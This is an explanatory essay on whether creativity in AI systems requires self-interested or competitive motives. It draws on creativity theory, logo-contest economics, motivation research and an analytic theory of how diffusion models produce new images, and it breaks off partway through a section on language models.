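# Whether creativity in AI systems requires self-interested or competitive motives

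## What creativity, motive and competition mean

People usually have a motive for creative work. A designer who enters a poster contest wants to win it, and may also want the prize money and the commissions that follow. An image model, a program that turns a written request into a picture, can answer the same brief with a poster nobody has seen before, and it does not seem to want anything. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether that difference matters for creativity. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a proposal for building general AI, bases a machine's drive to learn and explore on hard-coded survival principles, by analogy with self-preservation and the gathering of resources in humans. On that view, a machine without such principles would have no drive of its own to explore. Other writers judge creativity by the work produced and do not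 consider motive.

Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. "Creative" can describe a poster or whoever made it, and "competitive" can describe a contest or a contestant.

### Creativity and its kinds

Most psychologists define a creative thing as one that is both original and effective, where "effective" loosely means useful, correct or fitting. A random string of letters isn't creative because it isn't effective, and neither is a perfect copy of a good poster, because it isn't original. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, report that the article on this "standard definition", which Runco co-wrote, is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*.

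Originality in this sense requires only that the idea be new to the person who has it. Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz also invented calculus, because Newton did not copy it. On effectiveness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes a long dispute over ingenious methods of torture, which seem creative but are plainly not good. The philosopher Paisley Livingston proposes requiring only that the thing work as a means to its intended end, whatever the end is worth.

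In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways in which people or programs arrive at new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within a set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds new ideas that the rules already allowed. Her example is Dickens calling Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used more than most writers do.

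Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, open at both ends. Friedrich von Kekulé broke with that assumption by proposing that benzene was a closed ring, and a whole branch of chemistry followed. Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is vague. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes something newly possible, and even an amateur painter tweaks the style she learned, so somebody has to judge whether a given change is deep or superficial. Two writers may therefore agree on every fact about what a program did but disagree about whether it broke the rules of its field or only explored thoroughly what they allow.

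### The product and its maker

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes two ways of deciding whether something is creative. A functionalist judgement is based on whether the output is novel, valuable and to some degree surprising. An ontological judgement is based on how the output came about and what kind of maker produced it, including whether the maker took an interest in the task, whether it acted on an intention, and whether its past work shapes what it does next.

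The two judgements can differ. Franceschelli and Musolesi call nature functionally creative because it produces shells, leaves and landscapes that people find beautiful and surprising, even though no agent makes them. They also think that AI agents built around language models show combinational and exploratory creativity in what they produce but lack ontological creativity.

Philosophers have an older pair of labels for much the same division, "product-first" and "process-first". *Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint by Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), quotes the psychologist Teresa Amabile for the product-first view that judges of creativity should not need to know where a product came from. The standard reply is a thought experiment by the philosopher Berys Gaut. If somebody walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some pots of paint, and the spill makes a beautiful and original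 painting, almost nobody would call that person creative.

The spill shows that creativity takes more than luck, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. It does not establish what else is needed, and a wish to get ahead is only one candidate. A painter who cares only about getting a particular green right is not making her picture by accident, and she need not be thinking about a rival or the rent.

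Most process-first conditions in the literature do not require self-interest. Pearson and colleagues describe the most common one, intentional agency, as acting on goals that the agent consciously represents and desires. This requires a goal but does not specify whom the goal must benefit. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) instead requires a machine to engage with an environment, act to change the situation, evaluate the consequences and revise what it pays attention to. These requirements do not include self-interest either. Anyone who thinks a creative maker must be self-interested therefore needs a further argument.

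### Training and reward

Motives in AI are hard to discuss without knowing roughly how developers build these systems, because the usual terms ("reward", "incentive", "goal") sound like psychology.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a piece of text into a forecast of what comes next. The unit of forecast is the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. As Franceschelli and Musolesi set it out, the model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying its forecasts for each token given the tokens before it:

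p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

Training at this stage adjusts the weights so that texts people wrote get a higher probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls this first stage pre-training and its result a base model. To produce new text, a program draws one token from the model's forecast, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A base model continues text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or to follow instructions.

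Developers then post-train the base model, partly by training it further on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The evaluator may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or a simple check, such as whether the code runs or the sum is right.

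The score is called the reward, and the training program uses it to determine which way to move the model's weights. This doesn't require the model to enjoy the reward or work for it, as the word suggests. Developers can train a model that has no representation of the reward, and the model receives none in ordinary use after training.

Training may still leave goals in a model, but nobody can infer them from its reward alone. A developer can also supply a goal much more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as models equipped with tools such as memory and a web browser and set to pursue a goal, which a user often states in ordinary language. When an agent is told to repair a program, its goal is to repair the program, not to secure its own survival or standing.

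### Aims, incentives and motives

A motive is a goal that a system itself holds and acts on. It is self-interested if its object is the system's own survival, resources or standing, and competitive if its object is to do better than others, whatever the absolute result. The two kinds of motive often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A designer who enters a poster contest to pay her rent, and would be happy if every entrant got paid, has a self-interested motive but not a competitive one. A designer who would gladly submit a mediocre poster as long as all the others were worse has a competitive motive.

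Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give a scheme that keeps motives apart from the things people confuse with them. Their subject is open-ended search, which means search intended to go on producing new things without a fixed end goal, and their worry is whether anybody can keep such a search safe. The scheme is useful well beyond that worry. It has three levels:

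- The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get.
- The explicit incentives are the pressure that the algorithm really applies: the score, or the rule by which it keeps some candidates and drops others.
- The agent incentives are the goals that the resulting agent in effect pursues, where the search produces agents that can learn.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is nearly the same as what the designer wants. For example, someone who wants a program to sort photographs correctly rewards it for doing so. In open-ended search the two can be very different, because the incentive reflects a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something valuable.

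Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as an example, treating it for the sake of argument as though somebody had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution explicitly rewards only survival and reproduction, not intelligence. The humans it produced are driven by different things again, such as hunger and sexual desire. These drives were proxies for survival and reproduction in the environment where our ancestors lived, but they become less reliable proxies when the environment changes. For example, people use birth control, and according to the paper, more people in rich countries die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

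A process that selects for reproduction produced creatures that want food, sex and company, and that sometimes deliberately avoid reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues list creativity, along with love and justice, among the things humanity would eliminate as inefficient if it organised itself ruthlessly around reproduction. This is a philosophical judgement, and they offer no measurements to support it. But if it is even roughly right, a good deal of human creativity depends on people's motives differing from the selection pressure that shaped them.

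The same scheme applies to "competitive", which can describe the explicit incentive without describing the agent. Over many generations, competition for light has shaped the trunks and leaves of forest trees. Gaut says that a tree with an elegant canopy is not acting at all, since it has no desires or beliefs. The tree therefore has no desire to beat its neighbour, even though its canopy is partly a result of competition.

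Suppose an image model makes a thousand posters and an evaluator keeps the best ten. The posters compete in the sense that each one kept leaves one fewer place for the others. This is strong selection pressure, but the model that made the posters may not change at all. A competitive motive can also exist without a competition, as when a human designer still wants to beat her rival after the organisers have cancelled the contest.

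Writers on AI do not always make clear what they mean by competition. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that AI agents "incentivised to outperform one another" may try more unconventional or riskier solutions. The phrase could describe either a scoring rule that ranks agents against each other during training or an instruction to beat the others, given to an agent when it is used. If unusual solutions followed, the two set-ups would support different conclusions about motives.

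Experimenters can change a model's instructions without changing its training. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of language-model agents in which the researchers add a short motivational text to each agent's standing instructions. The default text states that agents have no set goal and may explore, survive, cooperate, compete or do anything else they like. One variant omits the text, and another urges agents to innovate and make things. Such text can direct an agent's behavior as hunger directs an animal's, but whether the agent then has a motive or only writes as if it had one is open to dispute.

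### Three claims about motives

The statement that AI needs self-interested or competitive motives to be creative could mean any of the following.

1. Without such motives, a system cannot produce things that are original and effective.
2. Without such motives, a system may produce such things but is not itself a creative agent.
3. Such motives make creative results more likely or better, without being necessary for either.

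The claim about products is the boldest and the easiest to test, because a single clear case of an original and effective product from a system with no self-interested or competitive motive would refute it. Shells and leaves may already be such cases, if Franceschelli and Musolesi are right about them. But living things took their forms partly through selection among rivals, so showing that competition as a procedure is also unnecessary would require products that came about without it.

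The claim about agents accepts that the posters are good, so no number of good posters can refute it. It concerns what being a creative agent involves, and people who accept the same experimental results can disagree about that. Its defenders also have to show that the motive must be self-interested or competitive. Merely having a goal is a weaker condition, as the painter with her green suggests.

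The claim that motives help creativity is a causal claim, and it is easy to confuse with stronger ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaut illustrates the difference by comparing creativity with generosity. If we learn that someone gave to charity only to improve his reputation, we conclude that he was not really being generous. We may also admire a painter less on learning that she painted gorgeous pictures only for fame, but we still call her creative. A motive can therefore make creative work more or less likely without being part of what makes it creative. Measuring this effect requires comparing people who work with and without a prize or a rival, and the results may not apply to programs.

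## What motives do for human creativity

Online logo contests nearly allow a direct comparison between people who work with a strong rival and people who work without one. A small business posts a short brief and a prize, freelance designers enter as many logos as they like, and the business pays for the one it prefers. Every designer in a contest competes for the same prize, but the strength of the rivals varies, and designers learn about it at different times. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018; final version in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2020) used 122 of these contests to study when designers try something new and when they rework what they already have.

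### Rivals and originality in logo contests

The average contest lasted about eight days, offered $250 and drew 96 designs from 33 designers. While it ran, the client could rate any entry from one to five stars. Designers saw their own ratings and the overall spread of ratings, but not the ratings of individual rival designs. Fewer than 4 per cent of rated designs got five stars. Gross estimates that a designer would need 12 four-star designs, or 137 three-star ones, to raise her chance of winning as much as one five-star design would.

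Gross measured originality with a program that reduces two images to their basic structure and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Two sample logos that share a circular frame but otherwise look quite different score 0.31, while two that differ mainly in their lettering score 0.71. A design counts as original if it is unlike the same designer's earlier entries in that contest, so the measure doesn't test whether it would surprise anyone else.

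Gross relied on the irregular timing of clients' ratings, since simply comparing contests with strong and weak rivals would prove little if the contests also differed in other ways. Some clients rated entries promptly and others took days, so two designers could face equally good rivals while only one of them knew it. He compared what designers did when they could see the ratings with what they did when the ratings had not arrived yet. As a check, he tested whether new designs were related to ratings the client had not given yet, and found no relation.

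Success made designers repeat themselves. Designers with a five-star design and no five-star rival made new entries 0.36 closer to their best earlier work than designers with low ratings or none. After a designer's first five-star rating, the next entry was typically a near replica of the rated design. A five-star rival reversed about half of this effect, or somewhat more in some estimates. In a summary for general readers, Gross compares the size of the change to the difference between his two pairs of sample logos, which is visible without a computer.

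One strong rival was enough to make the entries more original, and additional ones did not make them any more so. This helps to rule out another explanation, that designers who see several five-star designs infer that the client has broad tastes and might like something unusual. If designers were making that inference, each additional five-star rival should have pushed them further from their old work.

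Additional rivals made designers more likely to give up. Near the end of a contest, a top-rated designer facing one top-rated rival had a 52 per cent chance of carrying on and entering something original. With three or more such rivals, her chance of quitting approached 70 per cent. When Gross redid the analysis using each designer's estimated odds of winning, designers were most likely to produce original work when those odds were roughly even.

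He also wanted to know whether originality was worth the risk. The clients' ratings couldn't show this because they stopped at five stars, so he hired five professional designers to score all 316 five-star logos from 1 to 10. He excluded one designer's scores because she kept giving the lowest mark. The original designs were riskier, in that the professionals disagreed about them more, but they scored higher on average than the reworked ones.

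The finding has a fairly narrow scope. Strong rivals had no detectable effect on designers with lower ratings, who had little worth copying. Competition of any kind had few effects on first entries, which made up a third of all designs. Logos are also simple products, and a single client chooses the winner by taste.

### A worked example

Gross explains these patterns with a small model of a contest. The numbers below are constructed for illustration and do not come from his data. A designer's chance of winning is

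own quality / (own quality + rivals' quality)

where "own quality" adds up everything she has entered. She starts with a quality of 1. The prize is $300, and each new entry costs her $10 worth of time. She may tweak her existing logo, which adds 1 for certain, or try an original one, which adds 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise only 0.25. (In the model, failure divides quality by the same factor by which success multiplies it.) On average the original adds 1.375, more than the tweak, though it usually fails.

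| Rivals' quality | Chance of winning with no new entry | Chance after a tweak | Expected gain from a tweak, less cost | Chance after an original | Expected gain from an original, less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 95.2% | $2.99 | 94.2% | –$0.05 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | $12.73 | 17.8% | $16.06 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | –$7.09 | 2.3% | –$6.09 |

When her rivals are weak, she is already the favourite, and even a great success can't raise her chance of winning much above 91 per cent, so the safe tweak pays best. When she is well behind, her chance rises almost in proportion to the quality of her work, so the original is the better choice because its average quality is higher. Against very strong rivals the original is still better than the tweak, but neither earns back the $10, so she should stop. With these numbers, the original becomes the better choice once the rivals' quality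 passes 4, and it no longer earns back the $10 once their quality reaches about 35.

The designer in this example wants money, and the arithmetic doesn't assume that she also wants to beat her rivals. The competition comes only from the rule for awarding the prize. We can't separate the two motives in the real contests either, because a designer who needed the rent and one who wanted her rivals to lose would have had similar reasons to take a risk at even odds.

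### Whether rewards crowd out interest

Gross's designers were professionals working for pay, and the contest gave some of them a reason to be more original. But many psychologists have long argued that people are most creative when they do something for its own sake (intrinsic motivation), and that working for money, praise or a prize (extrinsic motivation) makes them less creative.

In *Motivation and Creativity*, Amabile (1985) tested how motives affect creativity in 72 young adults who were seriously involved in creative writing. Each wrote a short poem about snow, read a story, and then wrote a second poem about laughter. Before the second poem, one group spent five minutes ranking seven intrinsic reasons for writing, such as enjoying playing with words. Another group ranked seven extrinsic reasons, such as public recognition and financial security from a bestseller. A control group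 did no ranking. Twelve poets then rated the creativity of the poems on a 40-point scale, without being given a definition of creativity.

The snow poems were equally good in all three groups. The laughter poems averaged 19.88 after the intrinsic reasons, 18.78 in the control group and 15.74 after the extrinsic ones. Nobody had offered these writers a reward for a better poem, but thinking about money and recognition for a few minutes seems to have made their next poem worse. Amabile opens the paper with Sylvia Plath, who blamed her writer's block on wanting acceptance from editors and critics, which she said "ironically freezes me at my work".

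The usual explanation is that people working towards a reward focus on it, and so are less likely to notice the odd or unpromising details that lead to new ideas. They also have a reason to prefer the simple, predictable route, because it gets them to the reward sooner.

In *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), Eisenberger and Cameron called the harm that rewards do to creativity largely a myth. They argued that rewards reduce creativity mainly when they are given for trivial work, and that rewarding original thinking produces more of it. Their best evidence came from an experiment by Eisenberger and Selbst with schoolchildren. Some children had to make six different words from each jumble of letters, which takes some inventiveness, and others had to make only one. Within each group, some children received no money, some a little and some a lot. Afterwards all the children drew pictures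 based on printed circles, and the experimenters scored a drawing as more original if fewer children had drawn the same thing.

A small payment for finding six words made children's later drawings more original, while the same payment for finding one word made them less original than no payment did. A large payment had neither effect when the coins were in plain view beside the child, but in a second experiment it had the same effects as the small one when the experimenters put it out of sight. Eisenberger and Cameron conclude that people learn what kind of effort is rewarded and apply the habit to new tasks. They grant that a conspicuous reward can distract, so the two sides disagree less on that point than the word "myth" suggests.

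*Reality, intrinsic motivation, and creativity* (Hennessey and Amabile, 1998) replied that the critics had overlooked or failed to explain several experiments in which rewarded work was less creative. *Incremental effects of reward on creativity* (Eisenberger and Rhoades, 2001) reported further studies in which repeatedly rewarding schoolchildren for creativity in one task made them more creative in later ones.

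Much of the disagreement is about what earns the reward. In one of Amabile's experiments, children could use a camera if they promised to make collages and tell stories afterwards, and their collages and stories were less creative. That reward was for taking part, and no child could earn more by being inventive, so the result is about what Eisenberger would predict. The poems are harder for him to explain, because the writers had received no reward for easy work. His own drawing test measures only how rare a drawing is, though creative work must also be good. Most of the older experiments used children. Ravi Mehta, a professor of business administration who has compared money with social recognition as rewards for creativity, told the Illinois News Bureau that most of those experiments did not tell participants that the reward was for being creative.

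Experiments by economists, several of which Gross reviews, have not settled whether competition and other incentives make people more creative. Erat and Gneezy asked people to invent puzzles and found that those who competed produced less creative puzzles than those offered no incentive. Charness and Grieco found that strong incentives helped with closed-ended creative tasks but made no difference to open-ended ones. Bradler and colleagues asked people for unusual uses of a household object such as a tin can and found that a tournament raised scores, though perhaps only because people listed more uses. The experiments differ in prize size, participants, what the prize rewards and how judges score creativity. Gross adds that they treat competition as simply present or absent. If a close rival encourages originality but many strong rivals discourage all effort, experiments that differ in how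 hard people have to compete could easily produce contradictory results.

Both sides may also be right about different parts of the work. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) combines 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities, with more than 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation better predicted how well people performed, while incentives better predicted how much they produced. Performance is broader than creativity, and some of the tasks needed no originality. But creative work could follow the same pattern. For example, a prize might persuade a designer to enter five logos instead of two, while how much the designer likes the work affects how good each logo is.

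### Motives at work

Larger bodies of evidence come from questionnaires given to people in ordinary jobs. *Achievement Goal Orientation and Employee Creativity* (Nandi and Watts, 2025) pooled earlier studies of the goals people bring to their work. A learning goal is a wish to get better at something. A performance-approach goal is a wish to show ability, often by doing better than colleagues, and it comes closest to a competitive motive. A performance-avoid goal is mainly a wish not to look incompetent.

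Creativity correlated at r = .29 with learning goals (wanting to learn), .15 with performance-approach goals (wanting to outshine other people) and –.10 with performance-avoid goals (fear of looking bad). A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 or –1 a perfect one. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the differences in creativity that goes along with that goal, which is about 8 per cent for learning, 2 per cent for performance-approach and 1 per cent for performance-avoid. Learning goals therefore had the strongest link with creativity. Both performance goals are concerns about one's standing, but wanting to outshine other people went with slightly more creativity and fear of looking bad with slightly less.

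Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Motivational mechanisms of employee creativity*, combined 191 samples covering 51,659 people. They found that intrinsic motivation, confidence in one's own creative ability, and prosocial motivation (the wish to help others) each predicted creativity, even after accounting for the other two. This gives some reason to think that creative work is also associated with motives that are neither self-interested nor competitive, such as wanting to design a better wheelchair for one's brother.

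*FORRT's Motivational mechanisms of employee creativity*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists one replication of this meta-analysis. Banks and colleagues did it in 2026 with existing data, and the atlas records it as successful. The replication tested only the part about intrinsic motivation, so the result for prosocial motivation still depends on the original analysis.

None of these correlations shows that a motive causes creativity. People may become interested in work because they have good ideas about it, or a generous manager may produce both the interest and the ideas. Self-ratings may also inflate the correlations. Nandi and Watts found a stronger link with learning goals when employees rated their own creativity than when supervisors did, and an employee who thinks well of herself may rate herself highly on both learning goals and creativity.

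It is also hard to show from these studies that self-interest is necessary, because they compare people who have more of a motive with people who have less. Presumably everyone in them wanted, at least a little, to keep a job, draw a salary and be thought well of, so no amount of such data can show what a worker with no self-interest would produce.

### Courtship and status

Rivalry may lie behind a painter's work even if she thinks only about her painting. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the best-known case for this in *The Mating Mind* (2000), where he argued that art, music, humour and storytelling evolved largely because they attracted mates, much as the peacock's tail did. Growing such a tail takes resources that a sickly bird lacks, so the tail is a reliable sign of health. Miller thought that creative display gives similar information about the brain. A very large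 number of genes affect how the brain develops, and harmful mutations in any of them may impair what it can do, so a suitor's wit or inventiveness is evidence of good genes. Over many generations, people who preferred such partners would have had healthier children, who tended to inherit both the wit and the preference for it. Creativity could also attract mates by raising a person's status, since admired people tend to have more choice of partners.

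The proposal would explain why people put so much effort into songs and ornaments that neither feed nor shelter them. Critics have explained the same facts in other ways. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker suggested that music is a by-product that gives pleasure by stimulating abilities that evolved for other purposes, and compared it to cheesecake. Edward Hagen and Gregory Bryant argued in 2003 that music and dance evolved to show outsiders how well a group could cooperate. Another difficulty is that women and men both make art and don't differ much in their ability to do it, whereas only peacocks have the showy tails and peahens do the choosing. Miller answers that in humans both sexes choose, which is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test. We can't observe how people courted a hundred thousand years ago, and a link between creativity and romantic success today would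 fit several of these accounts.

Even if Miller is right, his theory concerns the selection pressure that shaped human abilities, and people's own motives can differ from that pressure, as they do with food and sex. A widow who writes poems and shows them to nobody is using abilities that courtship may have shaped, but it doesn't follow that she is courting anyone. At most, the theory would show that competition for mates helped produce creative people. It would leave open whether they, or anything else, must want to compete in order to create.

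### The jobs that motives do

The evidence suggests that creative work consists of several activities, so it is more useful to ask which of them a motive helps with than whether motives help creativity in general. Grant and Berry (2011) note that researchers credit intrinsic motivation with making people more cheerful, more flexible in their thinking, readier to take risks and more persistent. A person could easily have some of these traits without the others. For example, a stubborn person may persist for years with an idea that a more flexible person would have dropped in a week. Motives could affect at least five parts of creative work: producing variation, leaving what already works, choosing problems, persisting and selecting.

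Producing variation means coming up with candidates that differ from one another. Rewards can increase variation directly. Preschool children built more novel patterns with blocks when adults praised each new one, and trainers have taught porpoises to produce new behaviour by rewarding it. Eisenberger and Cameron point out, though, that the porpoises got into the habit of running through their old tricks first. Variation also doesn't always need a motive, since spilled paint can make a pattern that nobody intended.

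Giving up something that already works is a different matter. It requires that keeping it sometimes look worse than trying something else. The five-star designer could have produced a dozen new logos, but she had little reason to risk one until she faced a rival at about her own level. Boredom or curiosity about what else the brief allowed might also have given her a reason, and neither involves winning. Kekulé made the same kind of change on a larger scale when he gave up open chains of carbon for a ring.

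The experiments reveal least about how people choose problems, because the experimenter usually chooses for them. Gross's designers worked to a client's brief, and Amabile prescribed the subject and number of lines of each poem. This choice matters a good deal outside the laboratory. Somebody who wants money may look for a problem with a paying customer, somebody who wants to help may start from another person's difficulty, and somebody who wants to learn may pick something they can't yet do. Amabile cites one experiment in which restricting people's choice of task made their work less creative, so choosing a problem may also affect how people work on it.

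Ordinary self-interest looks most useful for persistence. Creative work has long dull stretches, and a wage or a deadline gets people through them even when their interest runs out. But in Gross's contests, the prize stopped motivating designers once their odds became hopeless, and they left. Persisting can also get in the way of changing course, so psychologists sometimes study persistence and flexibility separately. In *Do real or hypothetical rewards facilitate creative performance?*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2025) tested whether real rewards favour problems that need persistence while imagined rewards favour those that need flexibility.

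Selecting means keeping the good candidates and dropping the rest. It turns variation into something effective, and it requires a standard. A writer's motives can supply one, as when she cuts a line because it bores her or keeps it because she expects an editor to like it. But the person who has the ideas need not be the one who judges them. In the logo contests, the client did much of the selecting by giving entries star ratings during the contest and paying the winner at the end. A designer could use those ratings without sharing the client's taste.

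## New output from a generator that has no goal

Image models produce variation without any of the motives that lead a designer to try something new, and researchers can explain almost exactly how one simple kind of model does this. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) derives a formula that predicts each image the model will make from a given sample of random noise, even when the image is unlike anything in the training data. The formula uses the training images, the noise and the size of a small window of pixels, and has no term for a goal.

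### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to repair damaged pictures. During training, a program takes an image, shrinks its pixel values towards zero and adds random noise, a little more at each step, until only noise is left. At every stage

noisy image = √a × clean image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from 1 for the untouched image to 0 for pure noise. A neural network receives the noisy images and learns to estimate the noise in each one. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise and works backwards, using the network's estimates to remove a little noise at a time.

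Apart from a scaling factor, the estimated noise gives the score function, which is the direction in which to change each pixel so that the noisy image becomes more probable. (This has nothing to do with the score that an evaluator gives.) For a finite set of training images y₁, y₂ and so on, the ideal score at a noisy image x is

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × (√a·yᵢ − x) / (1 − a)

with the weights

wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − √a·yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √a·yⱼ‖² / 2(1 − a))

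Every training image pulls the noisy image x towards a shrunken copy of itself. The strength of the pull is set by a weight, which is the probability that x is a noisy version of that training image. The expression ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences over all the pixels, so the training image closest to x gets the most weight.

As the noisy image moves towards one training image, the training image's weight grows, which pulls the noisy image closer still. By the end, one training image has all the weight, and the program reproduces it. A model that learned the ideal score exactly could therefore only return copies of its training data.

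Kamb and Ganguli argue that any originality in a diffusion model must come from a failure to achieve its training objective. This is an extreme case of the gap Ecoffet and colleagues describe between what a designer hopes for and what the algorithm rewards. The designer wants new pictures, but a network scores best in training by copying the pictures it was trained on. If the network somehow wanted to do as well as possible in training, that desire would make it less original.

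### Mosaics of training patches

The models that Kamb and Ganguli studied use convolutional networks, which have two built-in constraints. The first is locality: the network computes its output for each pixel from a limited window of nearby pixels. The second is translation equivariance, which means that the network applies the same calculation everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A network with these constraints cannot match the ideal score, but Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best approximation it could reach. With locality alone, the score at pixel p is

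s(x)[p] = Σᵢ wᵢ(patch of x around p) × (√a·yᵢ[p] − x[p]) / (1 − a)

Only the weights have changed. Each weight now depends on how closely the small patch around p matches the patch at the same position in a training image, rather than on how closely the whole images match. Two distant pixels can therefore have different weights and move towards different training images.

A constructed example with two training images, one all white and one all black, shows the effect. White pixels have the value 1, black pixels have the value –1, and a is 0.5. The noisy image is a strip of two nine-pixel patches. The left patch averages 0.2 and the right patch averages –0.15, so the strip as a whole is slightly nearer to white. Under the ideal score, white therefore gets 78 per cent of the weight everywhere, and the whole strip ends up white. If each patch has its own weights, white gets 99 per cent on the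 left and black gets 98 per cent on the right. The strip then ends up half white and half black, unlike either training image.

Equivariance makes the calculation the same everywhere, so a patch can move towards a training patch from any position, not just its own. (The edges are an exception, since networks usually surround an image with zeros, which reveal where the border is.) Equivariance without locality would achieve little, as the model could only produce shifted copies of whole training images. With both constraints, it produces what Kamb and Ganguli call patch mosaics. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) describes the same mechanism as each patch of the image moving towards less and less noisy patches of the training data.

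With two training images, the ideal score allows only 2 outputs, the originals. If each image is cut into 16 patches, and the patches are treated as independent for now, a local score lets each position take its patch from either original. That allows up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 mosaics, all but two of them new. If any of the 32 patches can also fill any position, the limit rises to 32¹⁶, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

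Every pixel has its own patch, and neighbouring patches share most of their pixels. They have to agree where they overlap, which lowers the number of possible images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, each pixel of the finished image equals the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. For the black and white training images and three-by-three patches, this means each pixel must have the majority colour of the patch around it, so a single black pixel surrounded by white can't appear. The number of permitted images still grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

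### How well the theory fits

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained small networks on four standard image collections: handwritten digits, clothes, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and celebrity faces. They then gave each network and the formula the same 100 noise samples and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel using r², which is 1 when two pictures vary together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the median r² for the best convolutional network on each collection and for one network with attention, a component that lets distant parts of an image affect each other.

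| Training images | Network | Local formula | Ideal score (copying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | convolutional | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | convolutional | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | convolutional | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | convolutional | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

A second convolutional design scored between 0.89 and 0.93. These are very close matches, but Kamb and Ganguli set the formula's window size by measuring the trained networks, and they cannot yet predict it. The window starts large and shrinks as the noise clears, so the broad layout forms before the details.

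The theory also explains a well-known kind of mistake, in which the trained networks made trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in the process, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so part of a garment may turn into a trouser leg even when two legs are already forming outside the window. The formula predicted the same malformed garments.

The network with attention often formed a recognisable object from the mosaic that the formula predicted, for example by separating the object from its background. Many larger image generators use attention, so the local theory only partly explains them.

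Researchers still disagree about why the local account works. A survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), describes work by Lukoianov and colleagues that traces locality to the data. Even a simple linear method of removing noise becomes local when fitted to natural photographs, and imperceptible changes to the training pixels alter which regions a network responds to. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) argues that purely local methods must fail during a short stage in the middle of the process, when the network needs to use the whole image.

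In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither locality nor the training data is enough to explain a diffusion model's new images. They trained several versions of one convolutional design on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, made fairly realistic new faces. With four shrinking steps the network mostly copied its training images, and with two it produced distorted faces. Reducing the network's internal capacity blurred the faces. Since every version had the same data, the data alone can't explain these differences. Locality alone can't either, because some versions with the same window size gave very different results. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when its design suits the images it is meant to produce.

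These explanations all concern networks and data, and none requires a motive. The variation comes from the noise. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) notes that separately trained models often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, even when trained on different parts of a collection. Two human designers given the same brief would rarely produce such similar work.

This is strong evidence that a system can produce something original and effective without self-interested or competitive motives. The new images are not copies, and many are recognisable as shirts or faces, which is a modest kind of effectiveness. Shells and leaves were a doubtful case because selection among rivals shaped them. Kamb and Ganguli's formula, by contrast, makes new images directly from training patches, with no training run and no contest between candidate images. Competition may still have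 played some part earlier, since engineers presumably kept the network designs whose pictures looked best, but generating pictures with the formula involves no such choice.

### Language models and the leap of thought

A generator that only pieced together existing text would not get very far with a task like writing riddles. In the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers," the answer comes last, but the writer has to think of it first and then find two things, shoes and spies, that lead to it. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a leap of thought and presents four small tasks that require one.

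Two of the tasks are loosely based on Boden's combinational creativity. In the simpler one, an artificial network links five "parents" to 500 "children" each. Each training example lists two children and then the parent they share, and the model must produce new triples that are also correct. In the other, it must find triangles, sets of three points that are all linked to one another. The remaining two are exploratory. The model must write a jumbled list of links that can be rearranged into a single circle or a single line, and the arrangement can't be one from its training data.

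The measure is simple:

algorithmic creativity = number of different outputs that are correct and not in the training data / number of outputs

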